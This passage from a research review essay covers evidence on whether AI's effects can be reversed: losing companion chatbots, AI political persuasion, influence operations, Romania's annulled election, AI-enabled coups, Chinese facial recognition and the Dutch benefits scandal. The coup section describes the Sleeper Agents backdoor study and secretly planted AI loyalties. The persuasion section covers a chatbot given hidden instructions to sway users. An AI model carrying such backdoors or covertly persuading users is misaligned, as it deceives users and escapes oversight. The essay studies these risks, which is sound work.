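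How the company handled the change also seemed to matter. When it gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by about 49% more than when it did. This extra loneliness then faded by nearly 4% a day, fast enough to disappear in about ten days. Practical help may therefore prevent some of the distress, but there were only 19 cases, and the companies that offered help may have differed in other ways.

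These figures describe communities, not individuals. If posts became less distressed, people may have recovered, or the most upset may have left. A user who went back to seeing friends in the evenings would disappear from the data, and so would one who moved to another chatbot. The list of cases also leans toward bad ones, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access altogether or it had provoked documented complaints.

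### China's rules on AI companions

On April 10, 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules, effective July 15, for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules ban companies from encouraging emotional dependence and from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Companies must also give notice before closing a service, provide a way to appeal, step in when a user appears to be at risk, and let users copy their data.

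The rules did not set a single way to withdraw companions, and companies responded differently. Doubao and Qianwen, two widely used AI apps, shut down the chatbots that users had created, while some other companion services made changes and kept operating. Some users blamed the government for their loss, and others suspected companies were using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable product.

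For *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues read 89 discussions of the change posted on RedNote, a Chinese social network, and more than 3,000 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts in case their companions came back. Others copied conversations and character descriptions to another service, or tried to rebuild the companion on their own computer. A few gave up, including one who said goodbye and decided to rely on themselves.

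Moving did not always work. One user found that conversation still flowed naturally and that the companion remembered details of their past. Another said the companion's manner had changed, and that this felt like losing a lover for a second time. Users also organized boycotts and complained to companies and regulators, but Yuan and colleagues could not establish whether this achieved anything.

The researchers also could not say how common each response was, since people who moved on had little reason to post. Their data end on August 10, less than four weeks after the rules took effect. They had selected 34 posts written after the shutdown, but 14 disappeared before they could collect the discussions.

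People may get used to a replacement chatbot fairly quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companion. They still had that companion, so the study isn't direct evidence about people who have lost one. But it suggests that removing one product may do little to end someone's reliance on chatbots in general.

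A government can therefore make companies withdraw a companion chatbot more easily than it can make people return to human relationships. The Chinese rules left other companion services running, and some users moved to those. A complete ban would better test whether companions can be removed, but people with enough skill and money could still run a model at home.

### What nobody has measured

The withdrawal studies followed people for days or weeks, long enough to record a shock but not to find out whether people who lost a companion had more or fewer friends a year later. China's requirement that companies give notice before a closure could let researchers recruit users as soon as it is announced, measure their social lives while they still have the chatbot, and follow them for a year or two. Researchers would also need to record who moved to another chatbot, because those people would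 not have given up AI.

Researchers would have to measure behavior as well as feelings. Someone who has become a worse listener may not notice, and a loneliness questionnaire won't detect it. With permission, researchers could count the user's calls and messages to other people, ask friends whether the user had become harder to get along with, or watch the user settle a disagreement with a stranger. To detect a change in norms, they could limit companion chatbots in randomly chosen student residences, then see whether residents there, including those who had never used one, found company more easily than residents elsewhere.

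The largest gap in the evidence concerns children. Kirk and colleagues studied adults, and Li and colleagues studied university students. Fluent companion chatbots have existed for only a few years, so nobody has yet grown up with one. An adult who loses a chatbot can go back to old friends and to social skills learned before it arrived, but a child who has confided mainly in chatbots since the age of six may have neither. Similarly, a trainee doctor who has never worked without AI may have no earlier skills to fall back on.

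Companies have already taken AI companions away from children. Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, stopped working normally when its maker ran out of money, and research cited by Do and colleagues found that its loss distressed families. Character.AI, a large companion platform, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user brought legal and regulatory pressure. Some users posted that the ban was "absolute hell". Neither these posts nor the Moxie study can show how the children's friendships developed afterwards.

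Researchers could also study China's ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors. They could track how much time Chinese teenagers spend with friends and how well they handle conflict, and compare the trends with those in countries that still allow such services. Measurements from before July 2026 would help, because teenagers in those countries differ from Chinese teenagers in many other ways. It would also help to know how many Chinese teenagers got around the ban.

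## Whether AI persuasion lastingly changes political opinion

A chatbot that someone talks to every day could also influence how that person votes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recall that in May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice because they were so out of place, but a company that wanted to change its users' politics could give its chatbot subtler instructions, and users might never find out.

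### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some of them then chat with an AI model instructed to change their minds, while a control group has no such conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the first group averages 59 and the control group 50, the effect is 9 percentage points. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so this doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

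In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. Giving the models information about the user, such as age and political views, added less than one point. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence.

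Many of those factual claims were wrong. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time when it was given other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

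A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who argued through the same kind of text chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
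| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most of them later practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

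AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the debaters who had practiced against it.

AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

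These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could easily be due to chance. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

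Even a temporary change of opinion can have lasting results if it holds until election day. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which a six-minute conversation moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. A campaign that had such conversations with enough voters in the final week could win a close election, and the winner would govern for years after those voters had returned to their earlier views. Voters could usually correct the result at the next election, but some decisions, such as leaving an international union, take much longer to reverse.

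### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in the experiments so far were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if people used a chatbot for their own purposes and it argued with them at every opportunity. They built such a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting familiar with it.

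For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The others had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

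The researchers then treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (plausible range -1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). These are shares of voters, so they aren't comparable with points on the 0-to-100 agreement scale. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden effect was about a tenth of the open one.

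One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then showed everyone economic news and suggested topics, but 40% of that group still never saw the argument. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did see it, the effect was less than a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

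The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, when persuasion is at its strongest, but participants might have last seen the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject within a day of that survey, the hidden effect was about three times as large as in the whole group. Among those who had done so within a week, it was smaller than in the one-day group. These people were not a random sample, so this is only a hint that the effect fades within days. Weekly surveys during the experiment also showed no sign that the effect built up with repeated exposure.

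The results are good evidence against one version of the fear of unnoticed influence, that a company could turn millions of people against a policy by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence that users would protect themselves. People with the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less keen to keep using it, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but they used it about as much as everyone else during the experiment. A company might accept such a small reaction, so outside auditors who regularly put the same questions to a chatbot would be a more dependable safeguard.

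A slanted chatbot can still influence people who ask it about the subject. In an earlier part of the experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave some a rosy view and others a balanced one. The rosy version made people more favorable to social media, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. But in ordinary use, people fairly rarely ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in one week of September 2026. That share could grow as people get used to asking AI for advice.

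The experiment also does not show what a more determined company could do. It could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or favor one party across hundreds of subjects, though that would give auditors more to find. Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might spend with the same chatbot.

### Fake crowds

In all these experiments, one person talks to one chatbot. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about what many AI accounts could do together. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. The agents can also work on several platforms at once.

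Suppose a town is arguing online about whether to close a school. Three hundred of the accounts belong to a swarm run by AI. They have posted about football and potholes for a year, and now nearly all of them support the closure, each giving different reasons. A mother who opposes it concludes that most of her neighbors disagree with her and stays away from the public meeting. Her opinion of the closure hasn't changed, so an experiment that measured it would find no effect.

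Then a journalist exposes the swarm. The mother now knows that many of the accounts were fake, but not which ones. When she finally speaks up, someone accuses her of being a bot. Schroeder and colleagues argue that some attackers may welcome exposure for this reason. People who can't tell who is real may withdraw into private groups, or pay attention only to celebrities and politicians whose identity is certain. At the extreme, doubts about election officials and courts could make voters willing to accept a postponed election or the rejection of a certified result.

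Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms, governments and the press respond. Distrust of anonymous posts could also send people back to professional journalism. Platforms lose money when users leave, which gives them a reason to act, though they may do only enough to keep people from leaving.

In the best-known campaign from before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. Researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on what its human staff could produce. Both points are reasonable, but a study of opinions and turnout can't show whether the agency spread distrust.

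### What recent campaigns have achieved

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Neither looked much like a swarm.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research organization in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that these recruits produced much of the center's research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they also used it to write updates for their bosses.

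The campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, but it also interfered in local politics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, describes a fake recording that spread during protests in Bolivia in May. The speaker, supposedly an employee of the state water company, claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

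The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. It also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in batches. These comments were the closest either campaign came to faking a crowd, and they seem to have failed, since they attracted few likes or replies.

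OpenAI rated the impact of the Russian campaign at 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one at 4, while most campaigns it has tracked rate 1 or 2. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

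Other campaigns have spread less. OpenAI found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centers had gained much attention beyond its own accounts. The closest known case to a swarm may be the work of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Leaked documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) suggest that it used AI to study people's social media profiles and create artificial personas for campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents don't show whether the company influenced anyone.

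This record supports the view in *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. Reaching the right voters is difficult, and their backgrounds and personal circumstances influence their votes far more than online content does. However, investigators can describe only the campaigns they catch, and a good swarm would be hard to catch. OpenAI is also best placed to find campaigns that use its own models.

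### Romania votes again

In Romania, suspicion of online manipulation led the Constitutional Court to annul a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known politician polling at about 5%, won the first round on November 24, 2024. The court confirmed the result on December 2, after a recount, but annulled the election four days later, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

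In between, Romania's national defense council had made its suspicions public. According to International IDEA (2024), the council cited cyberattacks and Russian efforts to influence Romanian society, and criticized TikTok for promoting campaign videos without the legally required labels.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to any of this. The Venice Commission, a European panel of constitutional experts, noted that the court based its decision partly on the misuse of digital technologies and AI in favor of one candidate, according to a report quoted by the Romanian news site G4Media. But unlabelled videos, hacking and paid promotion don't require AI-written messages or artificial voters. TikTok uses AI to choose which videos people see, but it did so in every other election that year too. No one could establish how many votes the alleged manipulation changed.

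Romanians voted again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the second round with about 54% of the vote. A democratic state had replaced a suspect result within six months. This was a successful repair if manipulation had decided the first vote, but if it hadn't, the court had thrown out a valid election.

The court's annulment of the election itself gave people reasons for distrust. Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the second round and might have become president, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary, described the decision as "extreme and deeply concerning". The Venice Commission said people affected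 by such a decision must be able to present their own evidence.

The dispute over the ruling continued after the new election. Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026) describes an April 2026 interview in which the court's president was still defending it. She said that it had a solid basis in the constitution and that she had never felt direct political pressure. None of this measures how much trust Romania lost. Even with surveys from before and after, it would be hard to separate the effect of the annulment from that of the alleged interference, because Romanians learned of both within days.

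### Why trust may be harder to restore than an opinion

Someone whom a chatbot has talked into opposing a basic income may change their mind back if they forget the arguments, or if a friend or another chatbot makes the opposite case. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The average reduction was somewhat larger than the shift in opinion on basic income that open conversation produced in their own study. But a friend or chatbot can only persuade someone who is willing to believe them. A voter who suspects that any recording, article or court ruling may be fake has little reason to accept a correction.

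Trust in elections also depends on what other people do. A voter can change their mind about basic income on their own, but will find it easier to accept losing an election if the other side is likely to accept losing the next one. Once each side expects the other to claim fraud whenever it loses, neither can restore that trust by itself.

There is little long-run evidence on whether AI damages this kind of trust. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for up to ten months, longer than earlier studies of conversational AI persuasion, but they asked about policies and donations rather than trust. As with social norms, an ordinary trial could easily miss a general loss of trust, because the loss would affect both the treatment and control groups. Schroeder and colleagues note that trust in government, science and the media had already fallen sharply, so a further fall in surveys would not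 by itself show that AI was responsible.

Some distrust is sensible, such as doubting anonymous recordings, but it does damage when people stop believing accurate reports as well. Researchers could test for this by telling a random half of a large group about a real network of fake accounts, then asking everyone to judge a mixture of genuine and fake posts and to say whether they would accept the result of a properly run election. Repeating the questions for a year or two would show whether the distrust fades the way changes in opinion do. To learn about whole societies, researchers would have to follow the same people through several elections, in countries where fake accounts are common and countries where they are rare.

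## Whether a government that relies on AI can be brought back under democratic control

An election removes a government only if soldiers, police officers and officials act on the result. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens got in their way, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote against the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote to the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' passivity.

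Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will lose this dependence on people. Most soldiers and officials usually obey even terrible orders, but a ruler can't be sure beforehand that they will, and so has to avoid orders that too many might refuse. AI could do the work of people who might refuse, and could also help a ruler find and punish them.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a few people take over a state without much help. A military coup has always needed part of the army, and an elected leader who dismantles democracy from within needs judges, officials and party colleagues to cooperate. If AI could replace most of these people, they could no longer prevent a takeover by refusing to help.

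The paper describes three ways this could happen. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that one person. Second, someone involved in developing the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until whoever they serve needs them. Because AI helps to build later AI, this loyalty might pass from one generation of models to the next. Third, a few people in a company or a government could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

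Existing AI could help with some steps of a coup. It can pick out faces in a crowd, search intercepted messages for signs of dissent, draft decrees, look for weaknesses in an opponent's software and help steer drones. It could also help with propaganda, though when a chatbot changes people's opinions, the effect mostly fades within months. But it cannot occupy a city, guard thousands of prisoners or keep a ministry running without staff. Anyone who attempted a coup today would still need many people for this, and each of them could refuse or warn somebody.

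Secret loyalties are harder to assess. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A fixed response to a date is much simpler than a loyalty that could guide a coup, but the experiment makes it less safe to assume that a developer would notice a secret loyalty.

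Davidson and his co-authors want companies and governments to train AI to refuse to help with coups, to have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and to keep any one person from controlling all the most capable systems. An AI that refused illegal orders could be a more dependable check than a frightened conscript. But a general who wants an army to fire on a crowd has to win over many soldiers, while someone who controls a model could change every copy of it at once. The safeguard depends on who is allowed to retrain the model and whether anyone else would find out if it were retrained.

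### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The main data on whether AI already strengthens a government against its own people come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for a loop in which unrest leads local authorities to buy facial recognition software, the software reduces later unrest, and the sales help the suppliers develop better products.

The researchers combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. They compared changes over time across China's prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces.

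When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases by the police and other security agencies rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. So Beraja and colleagues also looked only at differences in unrest predicted by local weather, which affects whether people gather. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

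It was harder to find out whether the software worked, because the places that expect unrest buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that favored unrest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. Each additional standard deviation of earlier purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, but the margins of error imply a plausible range from almost nothing to about half. The reduction was larger where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and as far as the data can show, facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce it either.

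Police departments that bought the software hired fewer people a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. This is the study's closest evidence of a government needing fewer people who might refuse an order, though the government still needed police officers to make the arrests.

The suppliers benefited too. Within two years of receiving its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and some were for commercial customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

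The evidence for each part of the loop is fairly good, although the reduction in unrest is the least certain. But Beraja and colleagues estimated the parts separately. They did not show that the suppliers' newer products reduced unrest further, which would have to happen for the loop to strengthen. They also say that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI. And a fall in reported unrest may mean only that people are afraid, so their grievances could still emerge later.

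The data also end before ChatGPT appeared, and police can now use AI to search conversations and video as well as faces. But people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions in November 2022, after years of these purchases. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, though the protests were only one of several pressures on it.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later working paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that their political institutions tended to weaken at around the same time. The imports may not have caused the weakening, since a government already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy surveillance tools.

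### How the Dutch benefits scandal came to light

The Netherlands is a better test of whether a democracy can correct itself. Its tax authority pays parents an advance toward the cost of childcare and can reclaim the money later. From 2013, it used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the program raised an applicant's score if they weren't a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the program gave no reasons for the scores.

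A family under suspicion could lose its benefit while officials demanded documents. If a signature was missing or the parents had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill themselves, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. These penalties came from officials' strict reading of the law, a reading that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Many victims came under suspicion through fraud investigations into childcare agencies, not through the program. So the program affected which families were harmed, but most of the harm resulted from the law and people's decisions.

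It took years and many people to expose this. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, fought the authority on behalf of parents. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized its treatment of 232 families. The same year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered much more. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents.

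The authority stopped using citizenship in its risk scores in 2018 and abandoned the program in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned on January 15, 2021, two months before elections that were already scheduled. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again, and he led the next government.

The program was fairly easy to remove because it had only chosen which applications to check, so officials could still assess claims and pay benefits without it. Removing it would have been much harder if it had made the decisions itself and the authority had let its experienced staff go.

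### What the Netherlands could and could not undo

Compensation has taken much longer. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report, states that officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases and the applications for help with debts. Most of the remaining work concerns extra compensation for parents whose losses exceeded the standard payments.

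Palmen, the adviser whose warning went unheeded, is now the junior minister in charge of this work. She wants everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five parents choose to tell their story to a foundation, which works out what they lost. The foundation completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the target. Parents who use the ministry's online service instead can get an offer in about a month, a third of the time, but few choose it, perhaps because they don't want to deal with the ministry through another computer system.

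*Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (NPO Radio 1) reports that the total cost is heading toward €12 billion and that thousands of objections are unanswered. In October 2026, more than five years after the government fell, ministers were still proposing a law to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and local councils (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

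The ministry has also compensated parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources say that the ministry wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about these errors, and the errors delayed help for people the state had harmed. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

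The state can cancel a debt, but it can't undo some other losses. A couple who separated under the strain may not reunite, and nobody can give a child back the years spent in a home without money. Some of the children in this scandal have grown up while waiting for a remedy. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions submitted on December 3, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) refer to a recent ruling by a court in The Hague. The children of one affected parent had sued, and the court found the state liable for the harm they suffered.

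The Dutch case is good evidence that a working democracy can remove a harmful program and the ministers responsible for it. The correction depended on independent journalists, an ombudsman and members of parliament who could demand documents, so the case is weaker evidence about a country whose government controls the courts and the press.

### How often democracies recover

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, Sweden, uses experts' ratings to measure how democratic each country is. It calls a substantial decline autocratization, and a decline closely followed by a recovery a U-turn. *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), a study by V-Dem researchers, found that 52% of declines since 1900 became U-turns (102 of 198, according to a presentation by its lead author, Marina Nord). For declines in the last 30 years, the share was 73%. In 90% of U-turns, the country returned to its earlier level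 of democracy or a higher one.

These percentages are less hopeful than they sound, because a dictatorship can make a U-turn by becoming harsher and then relaxing again, without ever becoming a democracy. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end of 36 of the 68 U-turns in an earlier version of the data.

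V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief *U-turns* gives separate figures for countries that were democracies when their decline began. It counts 64 such declines since 1994. In 41 of the 49 with a known outcome, the country stopped being a democracy. Democracy later returned after 54% of these breakdowns. So a democracy that starts to decline will probably break down, and then has roughly an even chance of recovering.

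Recovery usually comes early or not at all. Countries that reversed a democratic decline did so within about five years of its start, on average. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after a decline lasting more than a decade. This may be because autocrats entrench themselves over time, as V-Dem believes, because countries with strong courts and united oppositions recover quickly and leave behind those that had poor chances from the start, or both.

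Bianchi and colleagues argue that even the recoveries seldom last. They found that nearly 90% of the countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to hold their new level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi held theirs that long, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

This result is probably too gloomy. The test counts a country as failing if its score drops by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a country can fail and still be a democracy. The data end in 2022, so a country that recovered in 2019 had time to fail but not to last five years. Bianchi and colleagues set aside five recoveries that finished in 2022, but mention no adjustment for those that finished in the few years before. The percentages also don't quite match the numbers of cases in the article. Still, with only two lasting recoveries in the data, the error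 would have to be large for the true record to be reassuring.

Their explanation for the relapses is persuasive. Autocrats leave loyalists behind in courts and ministries. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but its allies on the Constitutional Tribunal and in the presidency kept blocking the new government's reforms. An autocrat's successors may also come to like the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, was jailed under his predecessor and came to power in 2021 promising democratic government. He decriminalized criticism of the president, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organizing and brought in an intrusive cybercrime law.

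More countries now need to recover from democratic decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Only 18 were becoming more democratic, 10 of them through U-turns, meaning they were reversing an earlier decline.

### Why the record may overstate future recoveries

Nearly all these recoveries happened in states that relied on people for both information and force. According to V-Dem, the recoveries usually involved some combination of independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition and mass protest. AI could make several of these harder to achieve, especially mass protest if the police can identify the organizers early. Even a delay could matter, because the chances of recovery are poor after the first decade.

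The problem of inherited powers could get worse too. A new president who promised to dismantle a surveillance network may decide to keep it for a while to watch the old regime's supporters, and then for longer. In one respect, software is easier to deal with than the people an autocrat leaves behind, because a government can cancel a contract, whereas a judge may have a job for life and lasting loyalty to the party that appointed them. But the government can cancel the contract only if it wants to and has staff who can manage without the software.

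The record of past democratic recoveries is still evidence, because most governments continue to need people and AI doesn't prevent the mistakes that bring autocrats down. V-Dem finds that would-be autocrats who fail to destroy a democracy have typically mismanaged the economy or been caught up in serious corruption. Recoveries have also become more common over the past 30 years, even as governments gained much better tools for watching their citizens.

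East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million, and it knew a great deal about the opposition. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on October 9, 1989, the security forces did not shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. The government could not count on enough people to use force. Facial recognition gives a government more of the kind of information the Stasi collected. Armed machines that needed no soldiers would remove the government's need for people willing to shoot, and the historical record would then be a much poorer guide to whether it could be brought back under democratic control.

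### What would settle the question

One test is whether officials can still run a service without its AI. A benefits office could switch its system off for two weeks each year and have staff handle a normal number of claims, while outside inspectors recorded the delays and mistakes. If the office did worse every year, or managers began to say the exercise was too risky, the system would be getting harder to remove. Inspectors should also check whether the government owns the data and could move it to another supplier.

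Courts also need to be able to examine the system. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a different program, which combined personal records to find possible welfare fraud. The government had refused to disclose how SyRI assessed risk, and the court counted that secrecy against the government. Judges can stop a program they can't inspect if the law requires the government to justify it. But without inspecting it, they can't tell a mother why it selected her, or whether a corrected version is fair. A government could test whether inspection works by hiding a bias in a program and seeing whether court-appointed experts find it with the access a real court would get.

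The most direct test would be whether democracy recovers less often in countries that buy more surveillance AI. Researchers could record what each government had bought before its democracy began to decline, then follow the country for ten years. They would need to allow for the likelihood that governments buy more when they fear losing power.

The larger difficulty is that there are too few cases to study. Suppose surveillance AI reduced the share of democracies that recover after a breakdown from 54% to 30%, which would be a disaster. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 125 breakdowns, half of them in countries with a lot of surveillance AI. V-Dem counted only 41 breakdowns between 1994 and 2023. At that rate, it would take most of a century to accumulate enough cases to compare countries.

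Researchers could get an answer sooner from local data. They could repeat the Chinese study with recent purchases of facial recognition, and in other countries compare cities that bought it early with similar cities that bought it later. They could count protests and also record whether protesters won any concessions and whether opposition parties could still find candidates and volunteers. They could also count how many officials a government needs to stop a family's benefit or arrest a demonstrator, and how often one of them refuses.

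## Whether possible irreversibility justifies acting before there is proof

Researchers might need most of a century to find out whether surveillance AI makes democracies less likely to recover, and even a good trial of doctors' skill would take six years or more. Hospitals and governments will make many of their decisions about AI before then. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests began to study how people should make a choice they can't undo when they will know more about it later.

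### The value of keeping a choice open

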